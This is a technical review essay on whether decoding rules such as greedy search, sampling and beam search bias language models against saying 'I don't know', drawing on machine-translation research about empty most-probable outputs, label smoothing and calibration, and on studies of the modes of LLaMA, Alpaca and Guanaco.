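# Does autoregressive decoding bias language models against declining to answer?

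## How a model generates a response and what would count as a bias against declining

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT, produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure called the decoding rule picks one. The model then repeats the computation with the chosen token added to the text. Such models are called autoregressive because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

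Such models often answer questions they have no good basis for answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Judged by the first token of the response, the models leaned towards answering 27% of these questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. They also leaned towards declining about 29% of the questions that did have an answer.

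A bias against declining could come from training, which sets the model's probabilities, or from the decoding rule, which uses those probabilities to choose the text. Training is the more obvious source, but a decoding rule could in principle pass over "I don't know" even when the model gives that response a reasonable probability.

### From probabilities to text

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. Given the prompt and the response so far, the network outputs a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores, which gives positive numbers that add up to one.

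The probability of a whole response follows by the chain rule. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, it is a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(EOS | x, y₁, …, y_T)

The last factor in a response's probability is the probability of the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which ends the output. At every step, the model divides probability among EOS and all the other tokens. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and EOS has probability 0.9 after them. The response then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. An empty response consists of EOS alone, so its probability has only one factor.

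Products like this shrink quickly. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Seven such tokens in a row have a probability of about 0.0037 (0.45 to the seventh power), even though no other path is more probable. The probability of one exact string is therefore a poor measure of how readily a model declines. Measuring that requires adding the probabilities of different responses that decline, such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure who wrote it" and "There is no record of that book".

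Three decoding rules matter most here.

- **Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step. It never revises earlier tokens, as *Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, so it can miss a more probable response that begins with a less probable token.
- **Sampling** draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Pure sampling leaves the probabilities as they are, and Aboulalaâ shows that it is the only rule whose outputs are exact draws from the model's own distribution over whole responses. Two common adjustments change the distribution before the draw: temperature, which sharpens or flattens it, and truncation, which deletes improbable tokens.
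- **Beam search** looks for the mode, the single most probable complete response. It keeps a fixed number of the best partial responses, extends each by one token, keeps the best of the results and repeats.

Beam search only approximates an exhaustive search because there are too many candidates to check. Stahlberg (2019) notes in *Neural Machine Translation* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to twenty words than atoms in the observable universe. Beam search was long a standard method in translation, but according to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026. A bias that appears only under beam search would therefore not affect most chat models.

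### Abstention and refusal

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query". This covers cases where something is wrong with the question, the model lacks the knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety. "Declining" is a better word for this wide sense because it leaves "abstention" for cases where the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no determinate answer, and "refusal" for requests that the model treats as harmful or against policy.

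*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each ground. Two are cases of abstention. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is about a book that does not exist. The third example, a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, calls for a refusal.

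Responses that decline on different grounds can look almost the same, and they share some of the model's internal mechanisms. For each ground, Itai and colleagues computed the average difference in internal activations between questions that a model should decline and closely matched questions that it should answer. Adding this difference to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, during generation made it decline more often, and subtracting the difference made it decline less often. A difference computed for one ground also affected declining on the other two.

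The overlap is only partial, though. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that calls for abstention, one that calls for refusal, and an answerable control for each. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. A classifier trained to tell refusal prompts from their controls also worked fairly well on abstention, with 0.80 to 0.86 accuracy. A classifier trained on abstention reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on refusal, where guessing would give 0.50.

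Refusal and abstention should also be kept apart because decoding may affect them differently. A decoding rule can change the outcome most when the model's probability is divided between declining and answering, which is often not the case for plainly harmful requests. In tests by Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B declined every harmful request before any intervention, while its rates of declining ambiguous and unknowable questions still had room to rise. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) therefore generates a few tokens greedily, which is typically enough to tell whether the model is refusing, before it switches to high-temperature sampling. Abstentions may well have more varied wording and middling probabilities, so a result about refusals under some sampling setting is weak evidence about how that setting affects "I don't know" responses.

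### The fixed-weights test

To find out what a decoding rule contributes, hold the model's weights and the prompt fixed and change only the rule. Then compare two numbers:

- D, the total probability that the model gives to all declining responses, which is the sum of P(y | x) over every response y that declines;
- R, the rate at which the model declines under the decoding rule in question.

The decoding bias is R − D. It is negative when the decoding rule makes declining less likely and positive when the rule makes declining more likely. Pure sampling is the natural baseline because its bias is zero by construction.

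A low D results from the model's training, not from a bias in decoding. If a model gives all declining responses together a probability of 0.02, pure sampling will decline 2% of the time. Users may reasonably complain that the model rarely admits ignorance, but the decoding rule is reproducing the model's probabilities accurately.

We can't add up D over every possible response, but we can estimate the total by sampling many responses at temperature 1, without truncation, and calculating the fraction that decline. With 400 samples and a true total of 0.40, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

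Deciding which responses count as declining is harder. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. Researchers often have a second model judge the responses, and their instructions to it can be broad. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) tells its judge to also count responses that make assumptions or point out a problem with the question. A broader definition raises both R and D, but not necessarily by the same amount, so they are comparable only if the same judge, with the same instructions, produced both.

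D takes less computation to measure in some special cases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with abstention as an extra option, and measures the probabilities of the option numbers right after the word "Answer:". In that format, D is the probability of one token.

For free text, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the scores for the first token. They collected 17 tokens that typically open a declining response, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I", and compared the highest-scoring of these with the highest-scoring token outside the list. Whichever scored higher correctly predicted whether the model would decline under greedy decoding in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began to answer and then declined. This is good evidence that the opening usually determines whether the model declines,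 at least in these models and under greedy decoding. However, the comparison doesn't measure D, because it uses only the top token from each group and ignores the probability of the others.

### A running example

A model's most likely opening can be one that declines, even when the model is more likely overall to answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone asks a model who wrote an obscure novel. The model gives a probability of 0.40 to "I don't know" and 0.20 to each of three different names, so the total probability of giving a name is 0.60. For simplicity, this example assumes that each opening is a single choice and that the rest of the response follows from it.

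D is 0.40. Pure sampling declines 40% of the time and names an author 60% of the time, so its gap is zero. With the same weights, greedy decoding picks the most probable of the four responses, which is "I don't know", so it declines every time. R is 1.00 and the gap is +0.60. The model puts 60% of its probability on naming an author, but greedy decoding never names one because that 60% is split among three authors, each less probable than "I don't know".

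Greedy decoding is deterministic, so on any single question it either always declines or never does, and the gap is zero only if D is exactly 0 or 1. Showing a general bias in one direction therefore requires averaging the gap over many questions.

### Two opposite predictions

The hypothesis that decoding is biased against declining assumes that declining is a short, rare output. If openings that decline are rarer than openings that answer, they will usually rank lower, and greedy decoding only ever picks the top-ranked option. It would never produce a declining opening with probability 0.30 if a single answer opening had probability 0.35. Truncation removes openings that fall below its cutoff.

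Two further mechanisms could make this worse. Answers often share their first words ("The novel was written by …"), so their probabilities add up at the first step, and a left-to-right rule cannot go back to "I don't know" once it has chosen the shared word. Some systems also correct scores for length, which removes any advantage a three-word response had from being short. If all this is right, models assign a good deal of probability to declining that never shows up in the responses users see, and R should fall well below D under the rules that people actually use.

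But a simple argument supports the opposite prediction. Every additional token multiplies the probability of a response by a number no greater than one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token response has a probability of 0.66 and a forty-token response has a probability of 0.015. A rule that searches for the most probable complete response should therefore favour short ones, such as "I don't know".

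Translation researchers have seen this effect for years. Stahlberg describes a model translating "Her husband is a former Tory councillor" into German. Greedy decoding gives "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory". A wide beam search finds the shorter "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat", which omits the party but gets a higher score from the same model. In his tests on English–German translation, quality peaked when the search kept ten partial translations, then fell steadily as it kept more, because the outputs became too short. In the extreme case, the most probable translation is empty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents length normalization as a way to avoid favouring short sequences. This method divides a response's log-probability by a power of its length.

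The two predictions can both be true, since they mostly concern different decoding rules. Greedy decoding and truncation act on one token at a time, while the argument from length applies to rules that compare whole outputs. That argument predicts a bias towards short outputs of any kind, which does not always favour declining, since a bare surname is shorter than "I don't know".

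## Why the most probable translation is often empty

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers in neural machine translation (NMT) worked out what happens when a decoding rule searches hard for an autoregressive model's most probable output. They showed that a very short output can be the most probable one even when its probability is tiny. Most of their models only translated, so the results are only indirect evidence about chat models saying "I don't know".

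Older statistical translation systems benefited from keeping hundreds of partial translations in the beam, but neural systems did not. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight language pairs and found that the best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Beyond the best width, quality nearly always fell, mainly because the translations got shorter.

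*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) gave the effect its name and explained it in two steps. A wider beam keeps more candidates, so it produces EOS earlier. Among the finished candidates, shorter ones tend to have higher probability. Older systems also favored short outputs, but they stopped only after translating every part of the source sentence, whereas a neural model stops whenever it produces EOS.

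*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) reports that widening the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000 lowered its BLEU score from 24.9 to 3.7. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. With the wider beam, 37.3% of the outputs were empty.

### Finding the mode exactly

A decoder can produce a bad translation because of a search error, where it misses the model's most probable output, or a model error, where the most probable output is itself bad. Beam search can't cleanly separate the two, since even a very wide beam may miss the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated them with an algorithm guaranteed to find the most probable output.

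The algorithm relies on the fact that each added token lowers an output's total log-probability. If beam search has found a complete translation with a log-probability of −12, and a partial translation has fallen to −12.5, no continuation can bring the partial translation back above −12, so the algorithm can discard it and all its continuations. The algorithm searches depth-first, following one partial translation as far as it can before trying the next. Whenever it finds a complete translation that scores above −12, that score becomes the new threshold for discarding others. At each step it tries EOS first, which often raises the threshold early and allows more pruning later. Because the algorithm discards only translations that cannot be the mode, the best complete translation it has found by the end must be the mode.

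This is too slow for a working translation system but fast enough for research. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) later found the most probable translation for about half of their test sentences with at most 1,000 runs of the model each. Some sentences took 100,000 runs or more.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on a standard English–German test set of 2,169 news sentences. They used a Transformer, the architecture that today's chat models also build on.

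| Decoding rule | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and the usable decoding rules worked because they failed to find it. In his review, Stahlberg likened using a narrow beam against this model error to "fighting fire with fire". Widening the beam did little to reduce search errors, and a width of 100 still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

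The problem occurred across architectures. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned Transformer. The last figure suggests that better models have the problem less often, although the larger Transformer differed from the smaller one in more than size. Sentence length also mattered a great deal, and the mode was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

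The model's probabilities favour short outputs in general, not just the empty one, so forbidding empty translations doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source.

They also ran exact search with the length fixed in advance, on the 48% of sentences for which this was feasible. It matched beam search's BLEU score of 37.0 when restricted to outputs as long as those from beam search, and scored 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human translation. The model therefore ranks translations of the same length quite well but goes wrong when comparing translations of different lengths.

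### Local normalization and label bias

The probability of a short output is a product of fewer factors, but this only partly explains why the most probable translation is often empty. Training could in principle make an empty translation less probable than any reasonable one, and the training data should have this effect because real sentences do not translate to nothing.

An early explanation came from a system that suggested replies in chats. Its suggestions were too short even after training on billions of examples. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, traced this to the training objective. Compare a correct reply of several tokens with a wrong reply that consists of EOS alone. The difference between their log-probabilities has two parts:

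log P(correct reply) − log P(EOS alone) = m_L + m_R

Here m_L is the advantage of the correct first token over EOS at the first position, and m_R is the sum of the log-probabilities of the later tokens in the correct reply. m_R is always negative, and it gets more negative as the reply gets longer.

Training raises m_L, but once it is positive, raising it further soon brings little benefit. Regularization, which penalizes large parameters, then stops it from growing. The objective doesn't ensure that m_L is large enough to offset m_R. If m_L is 8 and each of 20 later tokens contributes −0.45 to m_R, then m_R is −9 and the wrong reply scores higher by 1. The problem is worse for inputs with many good replies. "How are you?" has dozens of acceptable answers, which must share the probability.

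Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the argument on artificial sequences. In their data, the best correct sequence had a probability of 0.54 regardless of its length, and a wrong sequence of one token had a probability of 0.40. Without regularization, a left-to-right model learned the correct margin between the two when the correct sequence had two tokens. As they increased the regularization, the margin shrank and eventually turned negative. With moderate regularization, the model ranked the wrong sequence above any correct sequence of more than two tokens. They also noted that with unlimited data and capacity, such a model would represent all lengths accurately. The chain rule is exact, so the error comes from estimating the token probabilities with finite data and regularization, not from multiplying them.

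Murray and Chiang emphasized a different property, local normalization, which means that the next-token probabilities must add up to one at every step. If the model gives a partial output too much probability, later steps can only divide that amount among the continuations. They illustrate this problem, called label bias, with a toy model that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. Suppose that after reading only "un", the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4 (the numbers are invented). It then splits the 0.6 equally among "a helicopter", "a chopper" and "a whirlybird", while "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and becomes the mode. Greedy decoding avoids this mistake because it picks "a" at the first step.

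EOS is the extreme case because nothing follows it, so the output's probability stops falling once it is chosen. Murray and Chiang describe the log-probability of stopping immediately as a budget that the full translation must not exceed if it is to score higher than the empty one. Their example is a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation had fallen below that by the third step.

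Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that this is not label bias. Strictly, the term applies to models that must commit to part of an output before they have seen the whole input, as the toy model does when it reads only "un". An ordinary translation model reads the entire source sentence first, so it has the information to give EOS a suitable probability. Local normalization might still make good parameters harder to find in training, but that is a separate issue. The objection seems right about the term, and it fits with what Sountsov and Sarawagi said about unlimited data. It weakens the budget argument less, because that argument requires only that the model overestimates the probability of stopping for some reason.

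The best evidence that left-to-right generation isn't enough to cause the problem comes from Stahlberg and colleagues, who used the same Transformer architecture for translation and for correcting grammatical errors. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, and even at a width of 500, beam search failed to find the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences. In grammar correction, beam search always found the most probable output at widths above 10, and quality levelled off instead of falling.

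They attributed the contrast to how many acceptable outputs each task has. Human translators word the same sentence in many ways, while there are only a few ways to correct a grammatical error. The grammar model put an average of 40% of its probability on its most probable output, so a short wrong output was unlikely to beat it. Within each task, search errors were also more common for sentences whose human versions differed more, though the correlations were weak (0.18 to 0.24). If the pattern carries over to question answering, a question with one short correct answer should be less prone to this problem than a request for a long explanation.

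### Is EOS miscalibrated?

Translation models may stop too early because they assign too much probability to EOS. In *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, Kumar and Sarawagi (2019) tested whether six published models were calibrated token by token. In a calibrated model, tokens with a predicted probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. They gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each position, so that its own earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. Their measure of error covered the whole vocabulary, not just the top prediction, and weighted each token by its predicted probability.

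All six models were miscalibrated, and their calibration was much worse for EOS than for other frequent tokens. The recurrent models overestimated the probability of EOS. When one English–German model gave EOS a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, it was correct only 60% of the time. The Transformer underestimated the probability of EOS.

A generally inflated EOS probability is therefore a poor explanation for empty modes, since Stahlberg and Byrne found many of them in Transformers. The Transformer in this study also lost the most from wider beams. Its BLEU score fell by 1.2 points between widths 4 and 12, while the recurrent models' scores fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points between widths 10 and 80.

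However, the test is not very sensitive to the probabilities that matter here. EOS typically has a probability of around 0.0001 at the first position, so an error there hardly affects a measure that weights tokens by their probability. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the Transformer underestimated probable tokens and overestimated improbable ones. EOS is improbable at the first position, so its probability could be too high there even if it is too low at the end of a normal sentence.

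Kumar and Sarawagi also corrected the model's output probabilities without changing its weights. One part of the correction lowered the probability of EOS when the model had not yet attended to much of the source sentence. Another part adjusted the temperature according to the token and its context. They fitted both on a small set of examples. BLEU rose by up to 0.4 points, and the drop in BLEU from widening the beam shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4 for the Transformer. For one recurrent model, the drop grew from 0.5 to 0.6. Poor calibration is thus part of the problem, at least for most of these models, but this correction did not remove the beam search curse.

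The paper gives a small example of why calibration matters for beam search but not for greedy decoding. The right answer is "That's awesome". A miscalibrated model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4, where the ideal would be 0.7 and 0.3. "Awesome" then has a probability of 0.6 after "That's", while "ok" has 0.91 after "It's". Beam search therefore picks the wrong answer, "It's ok", which has a total probability of 0.364, compared with 0.360 for "That's awesome". With the ideal probabilities, the totals would be 0.273 for "It's ok" and 0.420 for "That's awesome". Greedy decoding starts with "That's" in both cases, because the error doesn't change which first word is more probable.

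### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a training technique that prevents overconfident predictions. At the usual setting of 0.1, training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. Translation researchers routinely use it with Transformers because it improves ordinary translations.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, trained models with and without label smoothing and decoded 200 test sentences per language direction with a beam size of 512. For German to English, label smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43.0% to 52.5%.

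Their figures show how a small change per token can reverse the ranking. Without smoothing, the tokens of the human translation had an average log-probability of −0.40, and the empty translation had a total log-probability of −8.94. A 20-token translation with that average scores 20 × −0.40 = −8.0, so it is more probable than the empty one. With smoothing, the average falls to −0.51, and the same translation scores −10.2. The empty translation falls only to −9.41, so it is now more probable.

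Smoothing lowered the typical token's probability from about 0.67 to 0.60. These averages also imply a break-even length, above which a translation is less probable than the empty one. That length is about 22 tokens without smoothing (8.94 / 0.40) and about 18 with it (9.41 / 0.51). This is why smoothing worsened a problem that already existed, and why Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation of a long sentence was so often empty.

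Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, derived the size of this effect from theory. If a model fits its smoothed targets perfectly, the probability of every correct token is multiplied by about 0.9, a log-probability penalty of 0.105 per token. Shi and colleagues had measured decreases of 0.10 or 0.11 in their four language directions, close to the theoretical value.

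Smoothing also sets a minimum probability for EOS. In a perfectly fitted model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that minimum is 0.1/32,000, so any output of more than 121 tokens must score below the empty one, whatever the input.

Still, smoothing can't fully explain the empty outputs, because Shi and colleagues got 43% without it. No sentence in the training data had an empty translation, so EOS should have been among the least probable tokens at the first position. Yet they found that in the smoothed German–English model its log-probability there was −9.41, compared with −17.67 for the least probable token.

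They attribute empty outputs to the use of the same EOS token to end every sentence, whatever its length. The model has to make a single representation of EOS very probable at some positions and very improbable at others, so EOS keeps some probability at positions where no sentence ever ended. To test this, they gave sentences of each length their own end token. The log-probability of stopping immediately fell to −30.7, and empty outputs dropped from 52.5% to 2.5%. This is strong evidence that the shared token causes empty outputs, but the change did not remove the preference for short ones, since translations from the wide beam were still only 74% as long as the human ones.

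Uncertainty about length also makes empty outputs more likely. In the English–German data, source sentences of a given length had translations of many different lengths. Shi and colleagues removed sentence pairs whose target length was unusual for the source length, then trained again without smoothing. The share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20.0% when they kept the most common 75% of target lengths for each source length, and to 1.0% when they kept the most common 50%.

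A shortage of long training examples may be another cause. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (Provilkov and Malinin, 2021) compared beams of 5 and 400 on French–English translation. For 3% of sentences, the wide beam produced the same translation as the narrow beam but stopped partway through. BLEU on those sentences fell from 38.7 to 0.1, which accounted for most of the overall drop in BLEU. The full translations of those sentences averaged 54 tokens, while fewer than 10% of training sentences had more than 50. Joining several sentences into longer training examples made wide beams much less harmful.

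### Oversmoothing and sparse output layers

Empty outputs are the most visible case of stopping early. In *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021) checked, at each position before the end of a human translation, whether EOS had a higher probability than the entire remainder of the sentence. The oversmoothing rate is the share of positions where it did. For example, if ten tokens remain and each has a probability of 0.6, the remainder has a probability of about 0.006, so the position counts toward the rate if the probability of EOS is even slightly higher than that.

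The rate was between 34% and 56% in well-trained translation models. Adding a training penalty for such cases lowered it to between 3% and 17% and barely changed the models' average fit to the human translations. Models with much less of this error can therefore fit those translations about as well, but standard training doesn't produce them. With the penalty, wide beams still reduced translation quality, but by less, and results with narrow beams didn't improve at all.

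Another approach replaces softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability, with entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero. If EOS has zero probability at the first position, no search can return an empty translation. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, tested this in six translation directions by counting how often the empty output was more probable than the output of beam search with a width of 5.

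| Output function | Without label smoothing | With smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4% to 23% | 22% to 54% |
| Entmax | below 1% | 1% to 44% |

Entmax nearly eliminated the problem, but smoothing could bring it back, with results that varied widely between language pairs and sometimes between training runs. For softmax models, a smoothing of 0.1 also gave the best translations under the ordinary narrow beam. People judged models by their beam-search output, which helps explain why smoothing became standard even though it makes the mode worse.

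### The case against the mode

All of these explanations attribute the empty mode to a defect in the model or its training. Eikema and Aziz argued that much of the problem comes from searching for the mode at all. There are so many possible translations that even the most probable one may have almost no probability, and its properties then reveal little about the rest of the distribution.

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 good translations a probability of 0.00009 and gives the empty translation 0.0001. The good translations have a total probability of 0.9, but the empty one is the most probable single output. Exact search therefore returns it every time, while pure sampling returns it on average once in 10,000 draws.

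Real models were fairly similar. Eikema and Aziz trained models without label smoothing to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drew 1,000 pure samples for each source sentence. On held-out sentences from the training domain, the distinct translations among these samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average. On separate test sets, coverage was at most 9.1%. For 37.0% of the held-out English–German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

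The samples reproduced the lengths of human translations reasonably well, while the beam-search outputs were usually shorter. Empty samples were rare. Depending on the language direction, between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences had at least one empty sample among their 1,000, and those sentences had 1.2 empty samples on average. On the test sets, the range was 2.8% to 33.3%. These figures imply that fewer than one in 2,000 samples was empty across all sentences.

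For the empty output, the fixed-weights test compares its probability under the model with how often the decoder returns it. In the smoothed German–English model of Shi and colleagues, the empty output had a probability of about 0.00008 for a typical sentence, but beam search with a beam of 512 returned it 52.5% of the time, so almost all of that rate is due to decoding bias.

The model's probabilities are also partly wrong. Without smoothing, the typical probability of an empty translation in the same paper was about 0.00013. At that rate, its 4.5 million training pairs should include nearly 600 empty translations, but they include none. So the model does overestimate the probability of an empty output. The error is small in absolute terms, but searching for the mode turns it into a very large one. Both sides of the dispute are partly right, but Eikema and Aziz seem right about the part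 that matters most for what users see.

Pure sampling still translated English–German news much worse than beam search. Single samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 34.9 for beam search. They got better results from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar to the others on average. An empty sample has nothing in common with the rest, so it is almost never chosen. With 30 samples, this method scored 31.5 on the same test. It beat beam search when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala, for which training data was scarce.

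### Which decoding rules expose the problem

Whether a decoding rule produces an empty translation depends on what it compares the end-of-sequence token (EOS) with. Greedy decoding compares EOS with the other possible first tokens. EOS has a probability of around 0.0001 at that step, so greedy decoding picks a more probable token, even if the empty translation is more probable than the full translation it ends up producing.

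A narrow beam also protects against empty translations. In Murray and Chiang's rowing example, the empty translation ranked 622nd among the candidates at the first step. A beam of 10 drops it immediately, before the probabilities of the longer translations fall below its own. A beam of 1,000 keeps it, and after a few more tokens it is the most probable candidate. Exact search always finds the empty translation if it is the most probable one, while pure sampling returns it only with the probability the model assigns it.

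Liang and colleagues found the same dependence on the decoding rule when they removed the effect of label smoothing from a trained model's probabilities. The correction can't affect greedy decoding, because it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens at any step. It improved BLEU by at most 0.3 points at a beam width of 4, but by up to 2.8 points at a width of 200.

"I don't know" is short but not empty, so a beam may not need to be as wide to favour it as to find the empty translation. A narrow beam misses the empty translation because EOS ranks so low at the first step. In a model that has learned to abstain, the opening of "I don't know" may already rank near the top, so even a narrow beam could keep it long enough for its short length to give it an advantage over longer answers.

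## The most probable outputs of large language models

As with translation models, the most probable response of a large language model is often empty. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to find the modes, or most probable outputs, of models with 7 billion parameters. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the statistical name for choosing the mode.

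The researchers compared three related models. Meta trained the base model, LLaMA-7B, only to predict text. Other groups trained it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, producing Alpaca and Guanaco. All three models received the same 1,000 instructions, each under 256 tokens, from a public collection called Dolly. The search sometimes followed one response for hundreds of tokens, so the researchers devised a way to store fewer intermediate results and fit the search on a single GPU.

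| Model | Prompts with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 0.00011 |
| Alpaca | 16.0% | 0.000018 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 0.0000025 |

The typical probabilities are geometric means over the prompts. Pure sampling from LLaMA would return an empty response to a typical prompt about once in 9,000 draws, while exact search returned one for 707 of the 1,000 prompts. From LLaMA to Guanaco, further training reduced the typical probability of an empty response by a factor of 45, but reduced the share of prompts whose most probable response was empty by only a factor of 9.

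LLaMA's figure is weak evidence about chat models, because LLaMA wasn't trained to answer instructions. Yoshida (2023) points out in *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis covering the same experiments, that stopping immediately could even be a correct prediction for the web text LLaMA learned from. Alpaca and Guanaco are better comparisons, although both are small models from 2023.

### Why open-ended prompts are worst affected

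Guanaco's most probable output was empty for "Describe a plan for a road trip across Northern Italy" but not for "What is the oldest country in the world?" Prompts with longer reference answers had empty most probable outputs more often, as in translation. But length isn't the underlying cause. When Yoshida asked Alpaca to recite the Declaration of Independence, its most probable output was the first 151 tokens of the preamble, yet it was empty for "Write a brief paragraph of the benefits of attending Arizona State University", which has many good answers shorter than 151 tokens.

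As with translation and grammar correction, the difference is how many good responses share the probability. There is one correct way to recite the Declaration, while a paragraph about a university could begin in hundreds of ways, and each later sentence could vary too. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the response has a probability of about 0.000001, lower than Alpaca's typical probability for an empty response.

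Entropy measures this spread. It is the average of −log P(y | x) over responses sampled from the model, and Yoshida estimated it from five samples per prompt. Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes only for prompts whose estimated entropy was above a certain level. LLaMA also had them for some low-entropy prompts.

The probability of an empty response varied much less. For Alpaca, it changed by a factor of about three between prompts with short and long reference answers, and the other two models showed no clear trend. Empty responses became the mode on open-ended prompts mainly because every individual answer was so improbable.

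### How a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model can have a bad mode without any defect in the model or its training. Suppose a prompt has N good outputs, all equally probable. A fraction ε of the training examples are noise, and in these, one of M bad outputs replaces the good one, again with equal probability. A model that learns this distribution perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad output a probability of ε/M. A bad output is then the mode when

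ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which is the same as ε > 1/(1 + N/M).

If a simple sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad outputs, the mode is a good translation as long as noise makes up less than a third of the data (1/(1 + 20/10)). The abstract of a scientific paper could be written in perhaps 2^100 ways. With the same 10 bad outputs, noise would have to make up less than about 7.9 × 10^−30 of the data. If even one training example in a trillion is noise, the mode of a perfect model is a bad output, though pure sampling would return a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

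Yoshida and colleagues call these bad outputs low-entropy distractors. Their total probability is low, but there are so few of them that each one is more probable than any single good output.

Searching for the mode amplifies repetitive noise but removes noise that takes many different forms. If each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a one in ten chance of being misspelled, a sampled story has ten mistakes on average, while the mode has none, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word.

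This argument proves that a mode can be bad without model error, but not that real empty modes arise this way. Some training data does contain the kind of noise the argument assumes. Yoshida found that 0.39% of the German sentences in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament translations, had an empty English translation. However, Shi and colleagues found empty modes in translation models whose training data had no empty translations.

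Yoshida and colleagues also report empty modes that they attribute to model error. They trained GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. The training stories were clean, but the mode was empty for 28.7% of 1,571 test stories. They suspect that the model retained some of what it had learned in earlier training about where a text ends.

### The "nooutput" marker

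Alpaca provides a real example of a low-entropy distractor. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, its most probable output was the text "nooutput" in angle brackets. Yoshida traced this to the training data, where the marker appears 28 times in 52,000 examples. That is about 0.05% of the examples, but the marker was the most probable output for 4.6% of the prompts, about 85 times that share.

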